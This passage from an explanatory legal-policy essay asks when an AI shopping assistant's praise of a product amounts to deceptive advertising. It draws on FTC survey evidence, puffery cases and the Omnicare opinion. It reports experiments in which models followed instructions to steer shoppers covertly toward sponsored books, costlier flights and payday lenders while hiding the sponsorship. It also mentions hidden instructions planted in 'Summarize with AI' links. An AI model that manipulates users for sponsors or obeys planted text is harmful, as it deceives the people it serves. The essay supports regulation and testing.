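| Made with renewable materials | 5% | 54% |
| Biodegradable | 6% | 53% |
| Made with renewable energy | 4% | 48% |
| Non-toxic | 5% | 45% |
| Compostable | under 1% | 40% |

The often-quoted 61 percent is for "green" alone; the figure for "eco-friendly" was 56 percent. The FTC's main text presents both as plain shares of respondents, but its footnotes indicate that they are what remained after subtracting the share who gave the same answer for a control phrase. In its 2012 statement explaining the final Guides, the FTC confirmed that the averages across the attributes were also net of the control, as was the 27 percent who inferred that the product had no negative environmental impact. The shares who actually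 agreed were therefore at least as high as the reported figures.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objected that the survey had suggested the answers to respondents. It predicted that only "a minute fraction" would have named the attributes unprompted. It also argued that the control could not correct for this, because anyone who knows that composting relates to the environment will connect it with "green" more readily than with "new and improved".

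The FTC replied that 53 percent of people asked about "green" or "eco-friendly" volunteered at least one specific environmental characteristic, and 33 percent volunteered recycled materials. Subtracting the responses to the control term, "new and improved", changes these figures little. Only 4 percent of people asked about that term volunteered any such characteristic, which leaves about 49 points for the first figure and about 30 for recycled materials.

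The FTC's reply is convincing about recycled materials, but much less convincing about the rest of the list. One person in 471 volunteered that a "green" product was compostable, yet a net 40 percent agreed when compostable was listed as an option. The true figures probably lie in between, because people don't write down everything they believe, and a list of options can prompt beliefs they didn't already hold.

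A control phrase on the same subject makes the test harder. When a label named only one attribute, such as "made with renewable materials", an average of 23 percent of people inferred other environmental benefits. The average for "green" was 52 percent. The difference of about 29 points would still be enough for most courts.

Without prompting, 16 percent of people took the control phrase, "new and improved", to mean that the product was strong or durable, compared with one person in 471 for "green". So even a stock sales phrase can convey a factual message to a noticeable share of people.

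The FTC based its advice against calling a product "green" without qualification on this evidence. Companies may still use the word if they limit it clearly. When the label read "green - made with recycled materials", the average share of people who inferred further benefits fell from 52 to 26 percent. The advice also covers pictures. One FTC example is an advertisement showing a laser printer in a bird's nest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change."

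The Foundation had also argued that consumers regard such words as puffery that nobody can prove false. The FTC used the survey to settle this point, which the judge in the pasta case refused to do. Two other commenters thought the agency shouldn't base its advice on consumers' mistakes. The FTC answered that data on how consumers understand a claim are the best evidence for such advice.

The rule was still in place in July 2026 (eCFR, *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims*, 2012), although the agency had asked for newer survey evidence in a review it opened in 2022 (FTC, 2022). The survey is now seventeen years old, and the meaning of "green" may have changed. A company may rely on evidence that its own customers understand the word differently.

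The research does not establish that "excellent choice" works the same way as "green," which at least names a subject. People might interpret "excellent" in so many ways that no substantial share of them would take it to mean the same thing. In a conversation, however, the user's question often supplies the subject, and a survey can test whether people then agree on the meaning.

### Whether praise changes what people buy

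Airbnb hosts often reword a listing without changing the property, so Michael Thomas, a marketing professor at the University of Missouri, could compare bookings before and after the rewording. Thomas used ChatGPT to sort the claims in more than 219,000 listings into puffery and objective statements, and checked the method against court cases. According to the University of Missouri's *Why 'charming' matters* (2026), adding words such as "charming", "cozy" or "lovely" raised bookings by about 0.2 percent.

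Vague praise such as "charming" led to one extra booking in 500, about the same effect as an objective claim about an amenity or the location. A court that dismissed "charming" because it hardly influences anyone would have to explain why it takes the factual claim seriously.

Thomas also found no sign in the reviews that guests regretted their bookings. The flats may really have been charming, but a guest reviews only the flat she stayed in and may never learn that a better one was available at the same price. Most of the Trivago users who overpaid for a room would have had nothing to complain about in a review either. Hosts also chose when to reword their listings, so some may have improved something else at the same time. Only an experiment that assigned the wording at random could fully rule that out.

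Timmons, McElvaney and Lunn (2019), in *An experiment for regulatory policy on broadband speed advertising*, ran experiments on advertising slogans with Ireland's communications regulator. They asked 367 broadband customers to choose among four invented providers, two slow and two fast. The providers in each pair offered the same speed, but the one with a technical-sounding slogan, such as "Lightning Fast", charged more than the one with ordinary praise, such as "Great Value". The more expensive provider attracted 21 percent of participants.

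This result is less damning than it looks because nobody saw the same offers without slogans. The 21 percent therefore includes people who would have chosen the more expensive provider anyway, through carelessness or because they took a high price as a sign of quality.

The next stage, which had a proper control, asked participants to choose among four packages from one provider. The fastest and most expensive carried a technical-sounding slogan, ordinary praise or no label. Both kinds of praise moved people who had chosen fast broadband earlier towards faster, more expensive packages. The technical-sounding slogan had the opposite effect on people who had chosen slow broadband. Timmons and colleagues had not predicted this split, so it needs replicating, but it suggests that praise can attract some people and put off others, and that an average can hide this difference.

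### The investors who ignored most of it

Adi Osovsky, a lawyer, ran the experiment that best supports the courts' assumption that investors ignore puffery. Osovsky had expected to prove the courts wrong, after reading 233 federal securities decisions from 2009 to 2013 and finding that judges hardly ever justified the assumption.

Osovsky asked each of 465 people who invested in securities outside their workplace retirement plans to divide an imaginary $10,000 among four companies. The company descriptions came from real cases in which courts had dismissed the statements as puffery. Some participants read puffery about all four companies, and others read neutral statements about all four. The rest read puffery about two and neutral statements about the other two, with the pairs reversed for half of them. The table shows the average investments in these mixed groups.

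| Company | With puffery | With neutral statements |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | $2,205 | $2,538 |
| Turning plastic waste into oil | $2,974 | $2,240 |
| Home loans | $1,556 | $1,407 |
| Medical devices | $3,666 | $3,413 |

Only the difference for the plastics company was statistically significant. The home lender had boasted of "best-of-class governance", and the medical company had boasted of its "top flight leadership team". The investors seem to have read these phrases much as judges assume investors do.

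The plastics company, by contrast, said that Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Goldman Sachs were interested in investing, and that Bill Clinton had agreed to affiliate himself with it. Anyone could check these claims by asking those named, so most of the tests for sorting praise would class them as factual. The experiment therefore supports the courts' assumption about vague praise, but it also suggests that one court labeled statements "puffery" when they deserved a trial.

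The experiment had only 110 to 124 people in each group, and their choices varied widely. Osovsky's standard errors imply that the true effect of praise for the medical company could be anything from a loss of about $370 to a gain of about $875, so the experiment cannot exclude a sizeable effect. It also could not have detected an effect as small as the one Thomas found on Airbnb.

Participants also had to invest exactly $10,000, so putting more into one company left less for the others. The group that read puffery about the games company also read the claims about Buffett and Clinton, which may have drawn money away from the games company and hidden any benefit from the milder praise.

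Still, Osovsky reasonably argues that the real effect is, if anything, smaller. If vague praise fails when people compare four short descriptions, it is unlikely to succeed in a market with thousands of companies and very long reports. But Osovsky makes an exception for brokers, who can tailor what they say to clients they know. The experiment did not test tailored praise, which might have a larger effect. An assistant that has just asked about a user's carpets and pets can tailor its praise in much the same way.

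No general answer fits all the studies. Some vague words convey factual claims to large shares of people, and some praise changes what people buy, but much vague praise may do neither. A court or regulator therefore needs evidence about the particular words in the setting where customers read them.

### Who answers, and what they see

For a retailer's assistant, the survey respondents should be people who shop there, or might, and who would consider buying a vacuum cleaner. The FTC used a general sample because the Green Guides concern advertising to the general public.

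Online panels rarely match the public perfectly. Harris Interactive's *Green Marketing Survey* (2009) reports a response rate of 9 percent, and black and Hispanic respondents each made up less than 6 percent of the sample, about half their share of the population or less. The FTC replied that it was mainly comparing randomly assigned groups. Random assignment makes a difference between two groups trustworthy, but courts also ask whether the share of people misled is large enough, and an unrepresentative sample can make that estimate wrong.

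Participants should see the praise as customers would. The FTC only described its phrases to participants, as in "Suppose you see some wrapping paper advertised or labeled as...", and two advertising groups complained that this left out the context of a real advertisement. The agency answered that realistic cues would probably strengthen the environmental message. But in its 2010 notice, it had warned that the method might not suit a test of one particular advertisement.

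When testing an assistant's praise, the researcher should show participants the whole exchange as it appears on the site, including the user's question. An assistant words its answers differently each time, so the choice of example can decide the result. A plaintiff would pick the most gushing reply, while the company would pick the driest. It would be fairer to draw perhaps twenty replies at random from the company's records and divide the participants among them.

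Reading someone else's conversation may also be less persuasive than having one. A live chat would be more realistic, but each participant would see different words. A researcher could run a smaller live version to check whether the main survey understates the effect.

### Open questions, closed questions and the control

The survey should begin with an open question, such as "What, if anything, did this answer tell you about the vacuum cleaner?" The words "if anything" let people say that it told them nothing. The researchers who classify the responses shouldn't know which version each person saw.

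Closed questions come next, because few people write down everything they understood. Each should offer two opposite answers and a "neither" option, for example: "Did the answer say or imply that the assistant had compared this machine with others, that it had not, or neither?" A question about something that neither version mentions, such as the length of the warranty, helps identify people who agree with everything.

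The control is a version without the statement on trial. If the assistant said, "This is one of the best vacuum cleaners you can buy. It costs $180 and weighs seven pounds," the control keeps only the second sentence. Some people will still report that the assistant made a comparison, because they are guessing, not paying attention, or assume that assistants always compare products. The praise did not cause those answers, so the researcher subtracts them:

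net takeaway rate = share who take the message from the tested version − share who report it after the control

The right control depends on what the case challenges. An assistant that answers "Which should I buy?" by naming one machine may imply a comparison even without praise, just as Trivago's green price implied a better offer. If the control also names that machine, subtracting its result removes this effect along with the guesses. That suits a case about the words "one of the best", but a regulator challenging the whole recommendation would need a different control, perhaps one in which the user asks only what the machine weighs.

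### How large a share is enough

No statute sets the percentage of consumers who must be deceived. Tushnet writes that almost any court would grant relief if 25 percent were deceived, after subtracting the control group's rate, while most courts treat 15 to 20 percent as substantial. The FTC refers only to a "significant minority".

A judge who has already classed the praise as puffery may refuse to consider the survey, and then these figures won't help. The survey is therefore most useful to a regulator deciding whether to bring a case, or to a company checking its assistant before a regulator does.

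A high net rate does not prove deception either, because the message people take from the praise must also be false. If an assistant compared twelve machines before calling one of them among the best, its praise isn't deceptive for implying a comparison, however many people understood it that way.

### An invented survey

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether "This is one of the best vacuum cleaners you can buy" leads people to believe that the speaker has compared the machine with its rivals. The researcher randomly divides 1,600 shoppers into four groups of 400. Two groups read an assistant's reply, one with the sentence and one with its control. The other two read the manufacturer's advertisement, again one with the sentence and one with the control.

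| | With the praise | Control | Net takeaway rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 46% | 18% | 28 points | about 22 to 34 |
| Advertisement | 30% | 16% | 14 points | about 8 to 20 |
| Difference | | | 14 points | about 6 to 22 |

The interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. For each group, the researcher multiplies the share who took the message by the share who did not, and divides by the number of people:

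- assistant with praise: 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 400 = 0.00062
- assistant control: 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 400 = 0.00037

The sum is 0.00099, and its square root, the standard error, is about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points on either side of 28. For the difference between the assistant and the advertisement, the researcher adds the figures for all four groups, which gives a margin of about 8 points. If the participants had read twenty different replies, the margins would be somewhat wider because the replies vary.

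The assistant's 28 points would satisfy most courts, although the interval extends below the 25 percent that Tushnet considers safe. The advertisement's 14 points fall just short of the usual 15, but chance could easily explain the one-point gap. A court applying the existing test might rule against the assistant and hesitate over the advertisement, even though both used the same words.

To justify a stricter standard for assistants on the grounds that people read more into their praise, someone would need to show a difference like the one in the bottom row. Comparing 46 percent with 30 percent is not enough, because people also reported a comparison slightly more often after the assistant's control. Showing that the assistant misled many people is not enough either, since an advertisement might have misled just as many.

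With 100 people per group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −3 to 31 points, which is too wide to establish a difference. Even with 400 per group, the survey would miss a true difference of 8 points about half the time.

Apparent neutrality might not explain a difference of 14 points, because a chat also differs from an advertisement in other ways, such as replying to the reader's own question. The researcher could add two more groups who read the same chat but are told that the speaker is a salesman on commission. If their net rate were also 28 points, the conversation would be the more likely explanation, and human sales staff who talk to customers by chat would raise the same concern.

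No published study appears to have used this design. Studies of puffery have tested praise from human sellers, while experiments with AI recommenders have mostly measured what people choose and whether they notice sponsorship. For now, the claim that people read more into an assistant's praise than into an advertiser's is a plausible guess.

### Proving that the message matters

A takeaway survey does not prove materiality, the point on which Pizza Hut lost its case.

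The simplest approach is to ask people whether a statement would matter to them. The law professor Stefan Padfield did this with statements that judges had dismissed as immaterial puffery, and between 33 and 84 percent of the investors he surveyed called them important. Osovsky objects that only 45 respondents counted as reasonable investors. More fundamentally, people may call a statement important when a researcher points to it, yet ignore it when they invest.

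Tushnet proposes that courts presume a factual claim in an advertisement matters to buyers, because advertisers include claims to sell and probably know better than most people what works. This reasoning is weaker for an assistant if nobody chose its sentence to sell anything, but stronger if the company adjusted the assistant's style after seeing which replies led to purchases.

Where no presumption applies, an experiment should measure choices. If the case is about an implied claim, comparing purchases with and without the praise tests the wrong thing, because praise can increase sales by putting people in a good mood, the "compliant temper" that Learned Hand described, without making them believe anything false.

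A better design is to show everyone the praise and then tell a randomly chosen half of them the truth, for example that the assistant had not compared the machine with any other. Everyone then chooses between that machine and a rival. If the people who were told the truth choose the praised machine less often, the false belief was affecting the other group's choices. The participants should not have taken the takeaway survey, since its questions would have alerted them to the issue.

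Such experiments need many people. If about half would choose the recommended machine anyway, an experiment needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. Detecting an effect the size of the one Thomas found on Airbnb, which here would be about a tenth of a point, would take almost four million in each.

Only a company with many customers could run a test that large. A retailer that has tested a warmer and a cooler version of its assistant on real shoppers, and kept the one that sold more, may already have better evidence of materiality than a survey could provide. A regulator should ask for those results before paying for its own survey.

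## Look for payment behind the praise, and test whether a label cures it

"One of the best vacuum cleaners you can buy" reads the same whether or not the manufacturer has paid for it. An investigator who suspects payment has to trace the money, which can influence an answer in several ways. Most involve payment to the company that operates the assistant, but one doesn't involve that company at all.

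### How money reaches an answer

The most visible form of payment is a separate, labelled advertisement next to the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. (This is a different group from the Maier and colleagues who compared AI and human advisers.) OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning at an annual rate of about $100 million. If OpenAI keeps its promise that advertising does not influence the answers, nobody has paid for ChatGPT's own praise of a product.

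A company can also earn a commission on each sale. Travel and shopping sites have an obvious interest in commissions, and *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon among the companies whose assistants have to balance helping users against making a profit. A commission need not change the assistant's answer if every product pays the same rate, but when rates differ, the company has a reason to prefer the products that pay more.

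A company can act on that preference through training or through the assistant's instructions, the text it gives the model before the user types anything. Retailers already use assistants built to sell. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained on commercial conversations. Tannenbaum's firm monitors what assistants write about its clients' brands, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its own test used only five invented scenarios. A small model proposed a next step towards buying in all five when given sales instructions, and in two when given general ones. It clearly chose the right product in three of the five under each set of instructions.

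Sellers can bypass the assistant's operator through text on the web. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and sellers pay firms such as AirOps and Profound to get their products into the results. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The firm works out what shoppers are likely to ask, writes text that matches those questions, and places it on the seller's site and on sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit. It then asks the assistants those questions repeatedly to see whether the brand appears.

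The operator may be unpaid and unaware of any of this, so its contracts and instructions would show no payment. Much of the work is harmless, such as writing a clearer product page. But Wen and colleagues also cite a Microsoft report of "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. An OECD database records a 2026 case in China in which assistants allegedly recommended products that were poor or did not exist.

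All these routes were in use during 2026. Advertisers had also begun to advertise directly to AI agents. The study *Ads for Agents* (November 2026) measured tool servers that feed them advertisements.

The least certain case is an advertisement that the model blends into its own sentences. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues wrote in January 2026, in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, that no company had yet deployed this. Outsiders can't easily tell whether one has done so since, because such an advertisement is meant to read like the rest of the answer. Researchers have also designed auctions in which advertisers bid to change the probability of each next word. A label could hardly mark the paid part of an answer produced this way, because the payments could have influenced all of it.

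### Two experiments with 2,012 readers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a Princeton study, is the most thorough test of how paid persuasion affects shoppers. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked one book from 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards.

The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books were no better than the others and no better suited to the readers. If promotion had no effect, about 20 percent of readers would choose a sponsored book.

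The researchers ran the first experiment in January 2026 with three groups:

- **Search:** readers used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top without a label.
- **Chat placement:** an assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book in the catalogue's own words.
- **Chat persuasion:** the assistant also had instructions to talk readers into choosing the sponsored book, and never to disclose this.

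The second experiment, two weeks later, added two groups:

- **Labelled persuasion:** readers learned beforehand that the assistant would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Hidden persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to persuade readers without letting them notice.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
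|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The accuracy column gives the average score across readers. Each reader's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

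Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference. The large effect came from what the assistant wrote. Each chat group used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and results did not differ significantly between models.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024) had already found that a conversational model could shift consumers' preferences without their noticing. Salvi and colleagues add a large real catalogue, a comparison with search and a test of labels.

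Neither result shows that an assistant persuades people better than an advertisement. The search group saw sponsored books in a better position, but without a sales pitch. No group saw a search page with equally enthusiastic descriptions, which might have persuaded many readers too.

### How few readers noticed

Fewer than a quarter of the readers in the chat persuasion group reported any bias, although the assistant had instructions to be explicit. Even that figure overstates what they noticed, because some people will answer yes to a question about bias whatever they have seen. In the chat placement group, where the assistant used no sales talk, about 11 percent reported bias, and their guesses about which books it favoured were not much better than chance.

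Readers in the hidden persuasion group chose sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than those in the chat placement group, but they reported bias only about 4 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction to be subtle made the persuasion somewhat less effective at selling the books, but it also made the promotion almost invisible.

Readers who noticed bias were usually right. In the chat persuasion group, 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. The evidence was visible, but most readers either missed it or did not regard it as bias.

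A small study by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *The Siren Song of LLMs*, suggests why. They showed 34 people pairs of answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily objected when they perceived a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery and politeness or accepted them as normal for a chatbot. A shopper has no neutral answer for comparison, and one with no reason to suspect a commercial motive may take enthusiasm for a vacuum cleaner as politeness.

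### Praise for one book, doubts about the rest

Salvi and colleagues also classified the techniques in 1,207 persuasive conversations. They used three language models and counted a technique only if all three found it. The table compares descriptions of sponsored and non-sponsored books in the chat persuasion group, with examples from the researchers' coding guide.

| Technique | Example | Use for sponsored books, compared with others |
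|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | "An absolute masterpiece" | 96 points more |
| A link to the reader's tastes | "right up your alley" | 65 points more |
| Claims about reception that nobody could check in the catalogue | "Critics consider this a must-read" | 43 points more |
| Popularity as a reason to read | "a beloved modern classic" | 33 points more |
| Claims the catalogue proved false | An inflated rating | 3 points more |
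| Caveats and warnings | "it's not for everyone" | 55 points less |
| Flat, minimal description | "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" | 42 points less |

Nearly every sponsored book received evaluative praise, and the other books received almost none. A lawyer who looked only at the words would treat much of that praise as boasting or opinion. The claim about critics is a statement of fact, and the link to the reader's tastes may be one too, depending on what the reader had asked for. Outright falsehoods were rare, so a regulator who looked only for false statements would have missed most of the persuasion.

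Selective warnings were more closely associated with readers' choices than praise was. When the assistant warned about every book except the sponsored one, readers were about 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. Minimal descriptions of the other books were associated with a difference of 19 points, and links to the reader's tastes with a difference of 12.

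Superlatives had no significant association with the reader's final choice, but this does not show that they are harmless. The assistants praised almost every sponsored book, so the researchers had very few unpraised ones for comparison. The assistants also chose their own techniques, so a reader's behaviour may have influenced both the warnings and the final choice.

These results complicate a case about praise, because an assistant can also steer buyers through what it says about a rival product. Suppose it calls a sponsored vacuum cleaner "superb" and says of the rival, "It's decent, though some people find it heavy." If a survey removed only "superb" from the control version, the remark about weight would remain in both versions, and the survey could miss much of the steering. An investigator should therefore also read what the assistant writes about unsponsored products.

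### What readers did when they learned the truth

After choosing a book, each reader could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat placement group. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance.

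The overall change was only five points, but most readers had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the chat persuasion group, about 152 people had kept the book, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, now exchanged it for the dollar. Five people switched the other way. This is some evidence that the facts the assistant had concealed were material, since they changed what a noticeable share of buyers did.

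It is not strong evidence. The readers learned which books were sponsored, but they also learned that they had taken part in a study of manipulation, and some may have given up the book out of annoyance. The fall in the chat placement group, where the assistant had made no pitch, was only about 2 points smaller, a difference that chance could easily explain. In addition, the steering had affected which book the readers chose, but their second decision was between a book and a dollar. Letting them exchange the book for another one would have been a better test.

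The labelled group's share fell by 5.0 points after the explanation, almost exactly as much as in the groups without a label, so readers seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label. A company might still argue that the sponsorship was immaterial and never needed disclosing, because people choose almost the same books when they know about it. That argument assumes that readers learned everything that mattered from the label.

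A regulator may not need to prove materiality, because the FTC can presume it when a company intended an implied claim. An instruction to make one product "significantly more attractive" than the others would be useful evidence of that intent.

### Cheap books and forceful instructions

The books cost $7.40 on average and the readers were not spending their own money, so a poor choice had little consequence for them. Taste in novels is also personal, and the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites. Someone spending $400 on a vacuum cleaner would probably look at reviews, which the researchers had asked participants not to do. But a real advertiser would aim its promotion at the people most likely to respond, while the experiment promoted books at random. The effect on other products could be smaller or larger, and nobody can tell which from a study of e-books.

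The instructions were also unusually forceful. They told the models to "strongly nudge" readers and not to be afraid of being explicit. In the two groups without disclosure, they told the models that participants had consented to deception, which may have made the models more likely to comply. A retailer's instructions might be much milder.

Wu and colleagues tested a milder instruction, without human shoppers. They told 23 models that they were working for a travel site with airline sponsors and suggested favouring those sponsors. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64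 percent) than to users who seemed poor (49 percent).

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and asked to book. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and some described it more favourably than the flight the user wanted. Grok 4.1 Fast did this about 95 percent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus omitted it almost every time.

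A company could therefore end up with undisclosed paid praise after writing only a mild preference into its instructions, and the FTC does not have to prove that it intended to deceive. A corrective instruction may also fail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to serve only the customer, both usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time.

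### A request for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated these tests on ten open-weight models and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Of these, only the OpenAI models had been in the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials, and the OpenAI models in 53 percent.

The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. The rate fell to 1.0 percent for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the open models at 20.1 percent.

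A defence lawyer could argue that a user who can get honest advice by typing one more sentence is like a buyer who could have inspected the goods, which is the oldest reason for excusing a seller's boasts. But users have little reason to type that sentence unless they suspect that somebody has paid for the praise. The successful request also gave the assistant a rule, which was to choose the cheapest flight. That rule suits two similar flights at very different prices, but it would not help someone choose between a quiet vacuum cleaner and a powerful one, where the user wants the assistant's judgement.

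The replication also tested a case with higher stakes. Users described money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 out of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, which could have included warnings against a lender, but they estimate that this happened in fewer than 2 percent of replies. The models evidently promote sponsors of expensive products as well as cheap ones.

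Investigators who question an assistant repeatedly and use language models to judge the replies should have people check a sample by hand. When the researchers used such judges, the same 1,000 replies produced a sponsored rate of 47, 65 or 71 percent depending on the judge. In an early attempt, a technical limit left one judge's verdicts blank, and the rate appeared to be 4.7 percent. A company testing its own assistant could get a false all-clear in the same way.

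### What a label has to do

Disclosure is the usual legal remedy for a hidden payment, and the Endorsement Guides rely on it to let people discount paid praise. Salvi and colleagues warned their readers in advance and put a label next to each promoted book. They had predicted this would reduce the share choosing sponsored books, but the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant.

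The label may still have helped a little. Its true effect on the share of readers choosing a sponsored book could be anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 1, and the two groups came from separate experiments. But even a 13-point fall would have left that share at nearly half, compared with 20 percent by chance.

The 55.5 percent figure shows that the label did little to protect readers' choices. It does not show that the label failed in law, because it does not show that readers were left with a false belief. Someone who understands that a seller has paid for the praise and buys anyway has been persuaded but not deceived. The closest evidence on belief is that 60 percent of the labelled group reported no bias, but some of them may have thought "bias" was the wrong word for a promotion they had been told about. The survey did not ask whether they remembered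 the label or who they thought had paid.

The evidence about techniques gives a better reason to doubt the label. Only the sponsored book carried it, but much of the steering was in the descriptions of the other books. A reader who discounted the praise for the sponsored book could still have believed the warnings about its rivals, without realising that both came from the same instruction. To prevent this, the label would have to state that sponsorship affected how the assistant described every book on the list.

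The models sometimes used the label to promote the book, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance. That was false in this experiment, because the software had picked the sponsored books at random. A company that adds a label should therefore check what its assistant writes about the label.

The FTC already accepts that disclosure cannot cure a ranking in which sellers can pay for a higher position, as in its example of the headphone site. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant instructed in advance to call a particular vacuum cleaner the best. A "Sponsored" label discloses the payment, but the recommendation still implies that the assistant compared vacuum cleaners against the shopper's needs.

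A company that wants to rely on a label can test it with the kind of survey used for praise. One group sees the recommendation with the label, and a control group sees a plain list of the same products. Both groups then answer a question such as "What, if anything, decided which product the assistant recommended?" If many more people in the labelled group than in the control group answer that only their own needs did, the label has not cured the deception, however prominent it is.

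In the book experiments, neutral descriptions made far more difference than the label. When the assistant put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's wording for every title, 26.8 percent of readers chose a sponsored book, less than half the share in the labelled group. A retailer that sold the top position but kept the descriptions neutral would still have to disclose the payment, but a shopper who missed the notice would be much less likely to choose the sponsor's product as a result.

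## Check whether unpaid praise rests on anything

An investigator may search the contracts, the assistant's instructions and the web, and find that nobody paid for the sentence "This is one of the best vacuum cleaners you can buy." The vacuum may still be mediocre, so the investigator has to ask whether the assistant had any grounds for its praise and whether the law required any.

Under American law, advertisers need evidence before they make a factual claim, and an opinion can imply that the speaker has looked into the matter.

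### Evidence before the claim

Pfizer advertised a sunburn remedy called Un-Burn by stressing that it numbed pain. The company had tested the product's safety on animals and people, but had run no human tests of its effectiveness before the campaign. As evidence that it worked, Pfizer cited injections of one ingredient into guinea pigs and doctors' use of two ingredients for at least fifty years. In 1972 the FTC announced that an advertiser who makes a claim without a "reasonable basis" violates Section 5, even if the claim is true. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, the agency then dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, so no court could immediately review the new rule.

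The Federal Trade Commission called unsupported claims unfair in the Pfizer case. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, it also called them deceptive, because an objective claim implies that the advertiser has evidence, and people would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" needs at least the tests it describes. When a claim doesn't mention specific evidence, the amount required depends on factors such as the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing the claim and what experts consider reasonable.

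"Excellent choice" makes no objective claim, so the doctrine does not cover it directly. The *Duke* note cites a 1946 appeals court decision for the view that words like "excellent", "perfect" and "wonderful" are lawful puffing. It also quotes Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 amendment that extended Section 5 to deceptive practices. Asked about a manufacturer who calls his rayon the best in the world, Wheeler replied that the FTC could ordinarily do nothing if the man honestly thought so. But Wheeler was defending exaggerated opinions about "one's own articles", and a general assistant that recommends a vacuum cleaner is praising someone else's product.

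The doctrine can still apply through an implied claim. The FTC expects firms to know how people will reasonably interpret their advertisements and to have evidence for those interpretations too. If a survey shows that many shoppers take "one of the best" to mean that the machine outperforms most of its rivals, the company needs a basis for that claim.

An assistant writes a new sentence for every user, so nobody can check each one beforehand. But the company can hold evidence about the assistant itself, such as tests showing that the products it praises are usually good. The company needs this evidence before the assistant praises a product, because a firm breaks the law if it has no basis for a claim when making it. The FTC may still consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case.

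The specifications and a few independent reviews might be enough to support praise for a $100 vacuum cleaner, but would hardly be enough for a child's car seat. In the Pfizer case, the FTC accepted that experts' informed judgement could sometimes be sufficient. A company might argue that its model is such an expert, but it would then have to show that the model's judgement is reliable.

### "We believe"

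Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public, it wrote in the required disclosure document that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company. Pension funds that had bought the shares claimed that the payments it received from drug makers broke anti-kickback laws, but they did not allege that anyone at Omnicare had lied.

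In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still make the speaker liable, though, and Kagan illustrated how with a chief executive who believes that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market:

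- She may know that they come second, in which case she does not hold the opinion.
- She may add a false reason, such as a patented technology that the company does not use.
- She may be sincere but never have looked at her competitors' specifications.

The last possibility matters most for an assistant. Kagan reasoned that an opinion can convey "facts about how the speaker has formed the opinion", and that it misleads if the real facts are different and the speaker leaves them out. She found the same idea in the common law, citing the 1884 case about the "most desirable tenant". An assistant that calls a vacuum cleaner the best on the market without looking at any others is in much the same position as the executive.

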